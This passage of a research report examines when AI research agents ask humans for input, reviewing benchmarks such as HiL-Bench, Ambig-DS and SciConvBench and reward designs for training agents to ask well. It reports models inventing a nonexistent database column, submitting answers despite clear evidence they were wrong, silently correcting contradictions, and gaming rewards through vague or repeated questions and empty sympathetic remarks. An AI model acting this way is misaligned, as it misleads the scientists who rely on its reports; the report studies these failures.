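*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the AI research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists found through Ai2's earlier surveys. Many were happy to hand over large datasets, coding, documenting procedures and administrative work. They wanted to be able to check whether a literature review had left out conflicting evidence, whether the agent had used the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), the interviews showed no single boundary for acceptable use across tasks.

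These wishes only partly match the logs. The catalyst project's nine approvals included questions about methods and claims, but none about missing literature or what the agent had accessed. An approval request contains what the agent selected as relevant, so a scientist who wants to find omissions needs to see the search itself. Participants in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an agent for complex scientific data, valued links to the sources and a checklist of planned steps that they could change before the agent began, both of which would help scientists find omissions.

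Some of the scientists' reasons for staying involved have little to do with catching errors. One early-career biologist limited the use of AI in order to learn skills to pass on to students. Another asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from it. Somebody also has to take responsibility for the findings. Human approval before publication serves that purpose even when the agent made no mistakes, so the quality scores of AutoResearchClaw and HLER don't measure all of its value.

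Scientists may not work the way they describe in interviews. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This suggests that many scientists already give harder requests more attention, without following a fixed schedule.

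### Gates or triggered pauses?

The best arguments for fixed gates are that they don't rely on the agent's judgement, as the insurance study showed, and that they can make people commit early. In HLER, the researcher has to choose the question and approve the design before seeing the final estimates, which makes it harder to pick whichever design gives the most exciting answer. A triggered pause can't do this reliably, because it might come after the results. Gates also have better evidence, since AutoResearchClaw's three-gate mode and HLER both beat full autonomy, while nobody has tested SmartPause by itself.

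The best argument for triggered pauses is that nobody can predict where a new project will go wrong. A schedule drawn up at the start of the catalyst project would not have included a stop to compare formate densities. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) says that scientists need to steer a project as it unfolds, especially when new evidence changes what to test next. Triggered pauses also spare people routine approval requests that they might stop reading.

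Events, rather than the agent's confidence, can trigger a request for human input. In the catalyst project, the separate auditing agent was called in after events such as contradictory evidence, repeated failures, a new scientific claim, heavy spending on computing or an attempt to end the project, and it could then ask for a person. The identical results in the cross-validation study and the long stretch without progress in the network project were also events that software could have detected.

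The choice at each stage depends on how much time a mistake there would waste. Suppose that 5% of enzyme projects contain a serious mistake in data cleaning, and that a 15-minute check by a person always finds it. A gate takes 15 minutes in every project. A triggered pause that occurs in 10% of projects and catches 60% of the mistakes averages only 1.5 minutes per project, but misses a mistake in 2% of projects. The pause is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes, and the gate is better than the pause if a mistake would waste more than about 11 hours.

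On these figures, the enzyme laboratory should put a gate after data cleaning, where a mistake could spoil the model and the $6,000 order, and rely on triggered pauses for errors it could fix in an afternoon. But the 11-hour threshold assumes that the pause catches 60% of mistakes. If the pause caught only 20%, the gate would be better for any mistake that wasted more than about six hours.

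## Do current agents ask at the right moments?

Whether a laboratory can rely on triggered pauses depends on how many mistakes its agent would stop for. The most detailed measurements come from programming, where researchers can hide information from an agent and see whether it asks for it.

### How HiL-Bench hides information

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) adapts 300 existing tasks. In half of them the agent changes a real software project, and in the other half it answers a question by querying a database. People planted three to five blockers in each task, which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent can't settle by itself.

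| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | A question asks about "quick pit stops", but nothing says how fast is quick |
| Ambiguous | 36% | A question covers "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently |
| Contradictory | 22% | A request for statistics on northern California schools names southern ones |

Each blocker had to have one clear answer that the agent could neither find nor guess. Elfeki and colleagues rejected common defaults, such as retrying three times, because an experienced programmer could guess them. They also kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers.

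Most blockers appear only once the work has begun. For example, an agent can't tell that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers with access to the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without access. An agent that asks everything at the start would therefore miss most blockers.

An older language model from Meta plays the human. It compares each of the agent's questions with the task's list of blockers and gives the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one. A real colleague would probably be more forgiving and might also mention something the agent hadn't thought to ask about.

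### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers, and the agent asks three questions that each resolve a different one. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.75, so it scores 0.86. If it asks ten questions and only those three are useful, its precision falls to 0.3 and its score to 0.43. If two of the three useful questions were about the same blocker, recall would be 0.5, and the agent that asked only three questions would score 0.67.

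Ask-F1 can give the same score to agents that differ greatly in usefulness. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks two questions and resolves two blockers scores 0.67, and so does one that asks eight questions and resolves all four. Only the second agent can complete the task, because every blocker in HiL-Bench prevents a correct solution until it is resolved. If each question takes someone 15 minutes, the second agent also uses 90 more minutes of that person's time. Ask-F1 doesn't account for the loss from a failed task or the value of that time, so a laboratory shouldn't choose an agent by this score alone.

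### The results in April and December

In April, Elfeki and colleagues reported results for four models, counting a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With full information, the models passed 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they passed 4–24%. Elfeki and colleagues later revised the figures slightly, and this table gives the revised ones.

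| Model | Database tasks: passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Software tasks: passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

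The pass rates fell so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 13% of the time.

The best agents resolved fewer blockers in software tasks than in database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues think this is because models have learned a lot about common programming practice and use it to fill gaps, whereas missing company-specific definitions are easier to recognise. A research agent might have the same weakness. It might ask what "more heat-tolerant" means but use a standard buffer without asking.

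Newer models do much better. In early December, Meta's Muse Wonder led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 68.0 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 62.0, while GPT-5.3 Codex was last with 4.3. These appear to be pass rates, since GPT-5.3 Codex's score is close to its pass rate in April and far below its Ask-F1.

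Only part of the rise since April is due to better models, because Claude Opus 4.6 itself now scores 38.3 instead of about 24. The leaderboard still shows a large improvement, from 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77.3 for Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 (32.3 against 39.7), so a laboratory shouldn't assume that the next version of its model will be better at asking. Even the leading agent fails about one task in five.

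### How agents fail to ask

The four models in the April study failed in different ways. GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four blockers and a question could resolve only one. GPT-5.4 sometimes invented what it needed. In one task, it wrote a query using a column on economic resilience, even though the background information stated that the column did not exist.

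Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps but didn't always act on them. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 of its database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it could ask for help. In eight, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were useful.

The software around the model, known as a harness, also affects whether the model asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The researchers then gave both agents another tool for asking questions and tuned their instructions. Codex's pass rate rose to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only to 15%.

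Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Telling Codex that it must ask, and would fail otherwise, raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9, and Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. Some harnesses also discouraged questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, which is when many blockers appear. A laboratory should therefore test the model and harness together, with the instructions it plans to use.

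GPT-5.5 also failed differently depending on the harness. It did little checking in SWE-agent, the harness used for the leaderboard, while in Codex it often submitted work despite visible errors.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents can ask good questions but don't know when to ask them. HiL-Bench can test only part of this because every task in it has blockers. Telling an agent to ask questions could raise its HiL-Bench score but make it a nuisance on tasks where nothing is missing.

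### Tasks that need no question

In *Ambig-DS* (2026), Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk tested agents on both kinds of task. They made an ambiguous copy of each of 112 data science tasks. In 51 copies, it was unclear what the agent should predict, and in the other 61, how its predictions would be scored. For example, one original task was to predict the number of bicycles rented. In the ambiguous copy, the column with that number was named "val_1", a plausible false column was named "val_2", and the agent was told to predict "value".

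When five agents had nobody to ask about unclear columns, they chose the wrong column in 39–63% of runs. They flagged the choice so that a user could change it in at most 4% of their final answers. Letting them ask one question before they started cut wrong choices to 2–24% of runs.

Stoisser and colleagues then varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. With cautious instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions about 94% of the unclear columns and none on the matching clear tasks. But when the scoring method was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked under the same instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of tasks. Looser instructions produced more useful questions but also many needless ones. For instance, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on clear prediction tasks were about style.

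No combination of model and instructions worked well on both kinds of ambiguity. Instructions could change how often an agent asked, but didn't reliably make it ask about the right tasks. These models are now old, and the leaderboard can't show whether newer ones are better at choosing when to ask, because every task on it needs a question.

### How sure does a model need to be?

A model might proceed without asking because it overestimates its accuracy, or because it is willing to act on weak evidence. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju tried to separate these explanations for eight models. Each model made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Each case included a hint with a stated accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91% of loan applicants with credit scores above 700.

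DiSorbo and Ju compared how often each model escalated at different levels of hint accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to these rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
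| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. Model size didn't predict how cautious a model was. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The models weren't given the cost of an error relative to a question, so none of these levels is necessarily wrong. If an error were four times as bad as a question, the threshold would be 75%. GPT-5-mini would then act on many predictions it should escalate, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many it could handle.

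DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hints and measuring how often it escalated. Suppose a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that is 85% accurate. Its self-estimated accuracy is then 85%. If only 76% of its predictions are right, it is overconfident by nine percentage points.

By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one set of cases and 27 points too high on another.

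The inference assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. But a hint that mentions accuracy may also remind the model that it could be wrong. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, so a single rate could match more than one accuracy. The two-part measurement would still be useful in a laboratory, because overconfidence and an unsuitable threshold need different corrections. However, the models here couldn't investigate before choosing, whereas a research agent usually can.

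### What happens in everyday use

Coding agents in real use also seem to ask too little. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of almost 18,000 sessions that software developers had chosen to share, and found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%. Some of these objections concerned ordinary bugs, which a question couldn't have prevented. The developers were also early adopters, who may be unusually demanding.

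Some evidence suggests that agents ask more when they have reason to. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. This is compatible with Baumann and colleagues' finding, because interruptions are rare too. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

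Agents often ask late. Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask during simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100. Most first questions (72%) came between 25% and 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

Some newer models still rarely ask for clarification. When the agents in *PersonaCUABench* had to find information on websites, users often left requirements unsaid. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of these cases, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Asking didn't reliably help. Across the benchmark, in comparisons between runs of the same task with and without a question, four models did better when they asked and five did worse.

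### Asking about scientific problems

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for what they need to set up a scientific calculation. Its 1,142 cases are requests about fluids, solids, materials and equations, with information removed or contradictions added. For example, a request to simulate flow past a cylinder might omit the Reynolds number, which determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent. The models were told to look for gaps and could ask one question per turn, with 11 turns in all.

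GPT-5.2 was the best at finding missing information, but its questions resolved every gap in only 52.7% of cases. The best result for fluids was 29.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at contradictions, scoring 82.7% to GPT-5.2's 56.0%. An agent that reliably spots conflicting papers may therefore still fail to notice that a value it needs, such as the temperature, is missing.

The models also corrected some requests without telling the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a correct final specification in 31.5% of the contradictory cases about differential equations but never raised the contradiction. An unreported correction does no immediate harm if it is right, but the next one may be wrong, and the scientist won't know to check it.

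More recent models are better at recovering withheld facts. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused some of these cases and found that Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the facts, GPT-6 Astra 89% and the older GPT-5 nano 63%. These figures count individual facts, so they aren't comparable with the share of cases a model resolved completely. Each model also played the researcher who answered its questions, which may have made communication easier.

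The whole purpose of those conversations was also to ask for facts, whereas an agent in a real project has to interrupt other work to ask. *Position* (2026) describes a small experiment closer to a real project, in which an agent using GPT-5-mini could ask questions during ten complete research projects. When and how it asked could have been better. But the only reply it received was an automatic instruction to continue, so the experiment couldn't show whether good answers would have helped.

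Two findings from programming probably carry over to science. Some gaps appear only after the agent has opened the data, so questions at the start aren't enough. Agents also tend to fill gaps by assuming common practice. In SciConvBench, the models did worst on numerical methods and solver settings, resolving only about 10–21% of the gaps and contradictions there. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found a similar problem when agents reused eight neuroscience datasets. Most of their errors were in scientific interpretation or data processing, such as assuming what a variable meant without checking. Most errors also varied between repeated runs, so comparing several attempts might have exposed many of them.

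The pass rates from programming probably don't carry over to laboratory work. In HiL-Bench, the simulated human always knows the answer, and any unresolved blocker makes the task fail. In a laboratory, the technician may have forgotten the answer, an experiment may be a better source than a person, and some errors don't affect the conclusion. A programmer can also often run a test to see whether the code works, while a wrong melting temperature may look normal.

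### A test for research agents

A better test would have the agent redo finished research projects whose data and conclusions experts have already checked. The agent would work with archived data and a simulated laboratory, so it could choose experiments without using real materials. Testers would plant faults in some projects without telling the agent which. Each fault would have a matched task with the same goal and data, in which the agent needed no help.

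| Where the fault is | What the agent sees | What a person knows | Matched task that needs no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Forty melting temperatures run four degrees high | The technician replaced a faulty sensor that week | The instrument log records the fault and the correction |
| Papers | Two papers disagree about whether the enzyme needs calcium | The lead scientist knows that one used a different variant | The papers name the variants they used |
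| Instrument | The best recipes all give similar amounts of hydrogen | The technician knows that the detector saturates | The data file marks the saturated readings |

Some of the matched tasks should contain no fault, and the others should contain the same fault with enough information to resolve it, as in the table. An agent would do well on these tasks if it read the instrument log first, and badly if it asked whenever it saw something odd.

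Experienced scientists should try every task before any agent does. If none of them would have asked about a fault, it is unfair to mark the agent down for not asking. Such faults could stay in the test with a separate score, to show whether routine questions, such as what a detector's range is, catch problems that nobody suspects.

The simulated technician and lead scientist should answer only what their real counterparts would know, and otherwise say "I don't know." Each question would take 15 minutes of expert time, charged at a set price. The agent should know this price and roughly how much work an error would waste, because it needs both to choose a sensible threshold for asking.

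A missed escalation would be a case where the agent acted on a planted fault without first asking about it or resolving it. Asking about the sensor after placing the $6,000 order would count as a miss. A needless escalation would be a question in a matched task, or a question unrelated to the fault in a faulty task. When an agent didn't ask, the test should also record whether it stated its assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, separates agents that ask from those that assume and those that seem unaware of the gap. Experts would also judge whether the conclusion was right, since an agent can ask a good question and then misuse the answer.

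Here are invented results for three agents on 50 tasks that need a question and 50 matched tasks that don't. The last column is the sum of 15 minutes for each question and 10 hours for each wrong conclusion.

| Agent | Tasks with a missed escalation | Matched tasks with a needless question | Questions asked | Right conclusions out of 100 | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 55 | 450 hours |
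| Asks five questions in every task | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 500 | 85 | 275 hours |
| Asks selectively | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60 | 77 | 245 hours |

The selective agent loses the least time, although the one that always asks reaches more correct conclusions. If a wrong conclusion wasted more than about 14 hours, the agent that always asks would lose less time than the selective one. Reports of the test should therefore include the separate scores, so that each laboratory can weight them by its own estimates of lost time.

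The share of faulty projects matters too. Half the test's tasks need a question, but suppose only 10% of a laboratory's projects do. Suppose also that the selective agent asked 55 of its 60 questions in the faulty tasks. Over 100 projects, with the original figures for lost time, the selective agent would lose about 131 hours, the one that never asks 170 and the one that always asks 235. The agent that never asks looks much too reckless in the test, but it could waste less time in practice than the one that always asks.

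Fifty tasks of each kind would be enough to tell these three agents apart, but not to compare agents with similar scores. If an agent caught 70% of 50 faults, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. A useful test would need several hundred tasks, and its designers should keep some of them private, as Scale does with 100 of HiL-Bench's 300, so that developers can't train their agents on the answers.

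## How can an agent be trained to ask well?

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Whether an agent learns to ask therefore depends on how asking affects its score.

### Why a guess usually pays

An agent learns to guess instead of asking when a program gives it one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, and nobody is there to answer its questions. Even if it is only 10% sure, it expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from asking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that admitting uncertainty is never the best response under such scoring, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers this way.

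The opposite problem arises if somebody always answers correctly and questions don't affect the score, because an agent can then get full marks by asking about everything. Subtracting points for each question fixes this. If the penalty is a quarter of a point, an agent that asks once and then succeeds gets 0.75 points, so it should ask only when its chance of being right without help is below 75%.

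A program can set the same threshold when nobody answers and a question simply ends the task. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for asking and −3 for a wrong answer. If p is the agent's chance of being right, acting earns an average of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

which is more than zero only when p is above 75%. At 80%, acting earns 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. This is Chow's rule in another form: compared with a right answer, asking loses one point and a mistake loses four.

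For any threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 1 at a 50% threshold and 9 at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for a 75% threshold, apparently a slip, since their formula gives 3.) The penalty rises steeply near certainty. When a 15-minute question could prevent a 40-hour mistake, the threshold is 99.4% and the penalty is 159.

### When training erases the penalty

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the instructions, so that one model can be cautious on some tasks and bold on others. This proved hard to train in an earlier attempt, in which the model behaved almost identically whatever the threshold.

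*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common training method called GRPO. The method scores several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose a model declines to answer in four attempts, scoring 0 each time, and is wrong in the other four. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the adjusted scores are +1 for declining and −1 for being wrong. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which gives the same adjusted scores, so the model learns the same thing from both penalties. Only groups that include right answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve some of the difference, and those were rare.

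He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties then dominated the training, so the team gradually scaled down the scores for high thresholds. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a small Qwen model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%.

That is still short of the 90% requested. The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions the model had to answer from memory. Its accuracy on these questions averaged 38 percentage points below the target across ten thresholds. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but often failed to detect when it lacked a fact. Training also covered thresholds only up to 90%, well below the 99.4% in the example.

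### Teaching the cost calculation

In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models can apply such a threshold when told how accurate a prediction is likely to be. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when that accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above, which is the best policy if an error is four times as bad as a question. They then tried telling the models this ratio and letting them reason for longer.

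| What the model got besides the hint | Correct decisions, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct decisions, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 65% |
| The cost of an error | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Neither more reasoning nor cost information helped Qwen by itself. More reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the cost information was little use without enough reasoning to work through it. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

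DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen on worked calculations. Each calculation started with the accuracy given in the hint, multiplied the error rate by how bad an error is relative to a question, and checked whether the result was above 1. For example, a hint that is 91% accurate has a 9% error rate. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the result is 0.36 and the model should act. If it is 20 times as bad, the result is 1.8 and the model should ask. After this training, Qwen made the right decision in at least 98% of cases for every dataset and wording, including a dataset about film preferences that it hadn't trained on.

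Without the hint, the score dropped to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%, which was too optimistic. Even the 84% score overstates how well the model decides when to ask, because it includes cases where the made-up figure doesn't change the decision. If an error is 50 times as bad as a question, for example, the threshold is 98%, so the model asks with a figure of either 75% or 85%. When an error was only four times as bad, the made-up figure mattered more, and the model was right in just 48–68% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

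Research is like the version without the hint, because nobody tells the enzyme agent that its explanations of odd temperature readings are right 80% of the time. An ordinary program could do the multiplication without any training, so a research agent most needs training in estimating its own accuracy. A log of past claims could supply that figure for routine work such as labelling buffers, but not for a new kind of claim.

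*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train the estimate itself. The model states its confidence with each answer, and its reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If its real chance of being right is 60%, it earns 0.36 points on average by stating 60% and 0.27 by stating 90%. The model therefore earns the most by stating its real chance of being right, and the laboratory can choose a threshold later. But He and colleagues found that a model trained with a similar reward stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for a threshold of 99.4%. The method also needs training questions with known answers.

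### Rewarding useful questions

Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to find the blockers in HiL-Bench tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a score equal to the share of blockers it had asked about, but nothing extra for completing the task.

This reward penalizes needless questions only lightly. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. That may be a sensible way to train a model that hardly asks, but a laboratory where each question takes 15 minutes would want a larger penalty.

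The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, training separately for databases and software. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on databases and 17 on software, according to *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same group. This table gives the scores out of 100.

| Tasks in the test | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
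|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 18 | 30 | 46 |
| Software | 4 | 12 | 21 |

The model's pass rate rose from 11% to 24% on databases and from 1% to 7% on software. Each test had 30 tasks, so the model passed about four more on databases and two more on software, but it still failed most tasks in both.

The transfer between domains is encouraging for science, where training tasks are scarce. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning rules specific to databases or software. But every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so the model may partly have learned just that the question tool is worth using.

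Training that includes clear tasks can discourage such a habit. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a Qwen model to answer questions about financial tables, and 16% of the questions were ambiguous. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. A second reward measured how useful each clarifying question was. A frozen copy of the model estimated the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply, and the trained model earned more if the reply raised that probability.

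| Rewards in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Only for useful questions | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Only for asking at the right time | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The reward for timing made the model ask much more often, and the reward for usefulness improved its questions. In one example, a user wanted a number that the table gave for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the user just repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

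Even so, the trained model asked too often. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would request clarification on 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 60% of its requests would therefore be needless. Because clear questions are so common, even a modest error rate on them produces many interruptions. A laboratory should therefore train its agent on a realistic share of projects that need no help, or penalise needless questions more heavily.

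### Building training tasks for science

The most direct way to reward a question would be by its effect on the final result, but measuring that effect takes a complete run. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rejects this approach even for software, where a run may have 30 steps, and instead scores questions for relevance, variety, lack of repetition and whether the user can answer them. In science, a complete run could also use up real materials, so training needs the same archived data and simulated laboratory as the proposed test for research agents.

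Tasks with hidden faults are the easiest to produce in large numbers. A program could take an archive that experts have checked and raise one week's temperatures by four degrees, swap two sample labels, or cap every reading at a detector's limit. It can record where it planted the fault and use that to score the agent automatically. But if every planted temperature error is exactly four degrees, the agent may learn to recognize that pattern rather than faults in general. The faults should therefore vary, and some should come from real incidents such as the saturated detector in Liverpool.

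A person can build a task by removing a fact the agent needs and giving it to a simulated colleague. Elfeki and colleagues' rules for blockers are a useful template: the fact must not remain anywhere in the agent's files, the answer to one question must not reveal another, and no placeholder may mark the gap. These rules are easy to break. Someone might delete the calcium concentration from the methods but leave it in a file name. Each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review, so good tasks of this kind take a lot of work. Weidener and colleagues' system pauses in situations such as contradictory findings or incompatible next steps, which could help people decide what to withhold.

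An agent could also train by replaying finished projects, as in the proposed test. The 20 science topics in Liu and colleagues' benchmark could be a starting point. They include ten in high-energy physics and seven in systems biology, each with a reference figure or simulation to compare against. A replay has no result to return when the agent chooses an experiment that nobody ran, so it works best with exhaustive records, like those used in the gene searches, or with a good simulator. Published results may also have been in the agent's training data, so unpublished projects are safer.

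Replays allow a more direct reward. When the agent is unsure whether to ask, the software could copy the project, have the agent ask in one copy and continue without asking in the other, and compare the results. If asking saves eight hours and takes 15 minutes, the reward is 7.75 hours. If both copies reach the same conclusion equally fast, the reward is minus 15 minutes. Li and colleagues' reward for useful questions is a less demanding version of this comparison, but it measures only whether the reply made the right answer more likely.

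The simulated expert should sometimes be wrong. If every reply is right, as in HiL-Bench, the agent has no reason to doubt any of them. It then learns a threshold suited to a perfect expert, which is too high for a real technician. The wrong answers also have to be believable. For example, a simulated technician might remember replacing the sensor but name the wrong week, and the agent should lose points if it accepts that answer without checking the instrument log.

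The expert should also be unavailable at times. If a reply takes until morning, the agent can learn to ask before the technician leaves and to spend the night on work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent that always gets an instant reply during training has no reason to learn either habit. Li and colleagues say the effect of noisier or human answers on their method remains to be studied, so the benefit of training with fallible experts is still a guess.

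### Questions asked to collect reward

An agent may learn to ask questions that earn reward even when the answers are useless. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that this happens when a simulated user is too helpful. If a vague question prompts the user to explain everything, the agent has no reason to work out what is missing. *InfoPO* (2026) calls this "open-question reward hacking" and checks for it by comparing the rewards for open questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", with those for specific ones, such as asking for an order number.

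Deng and colleagues' remedy is to train with a strict simulated user, who gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. They trained a small model this way on retail tasks, rewarding questions that made the user's goal easier to predict. The model advised another agent, whose success rate rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on new retail tasks and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, a kind the model hadn't trained on. When the reward was instead an AI judge's score for question quality, retail success was also 18.3%, but airline success fell to 8.0%. So questions that look good to a judge may not help. The comparison tests the remedy only in part, because it varied the reward and not how strict the user was. The airline results also come from only 50 tasks.

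A model can also raise its reward by repeating itself. In related work on training models to write critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward for recall led to far too many critiques. A reward based on F1, the same kind of average as Ask-F1, eventually led the model to repeat the same critiques word for word.

Ask-F1 could have this problem too. Suppose an agent asks four questions in a task with four blockers, and two of the questions each find a different blocker. Its score is 0.5. If it then repeats one of the useful questions six times, its precision rises from 50% to 80% and its score to 0.62, although it has learned nothing new. Elfeki and colleagues' training reward prevents this by deducting points for duplicates.

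People can also read the highest-scoring conversations. While training *Doctor-R1* (2025), a model that questions simulated patients, its developers reviewed about 50 a day. Early in training, they found the model repeating sympathetic remarks that raised its empathy score but gathered little information. So such reviews can catch a problem the automatic score misses, at least when it is easy to see.

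### Habits learned from the simulated human

An agent trained with one simulated person may learn to suit that person. HiL-Bench rewards only narrow questions, so an agent trained on it may learn to send four short messages when a technician would prefer one.

A strict simulated user makes this worse. It would probably reject "Did you notice anything about the samples?" as too vague, though that question could have helped in Liverpool. Rejecting vague questions stops an agent from fishing for information, but it can also stop the agent from asking about things it has no way to suspect.

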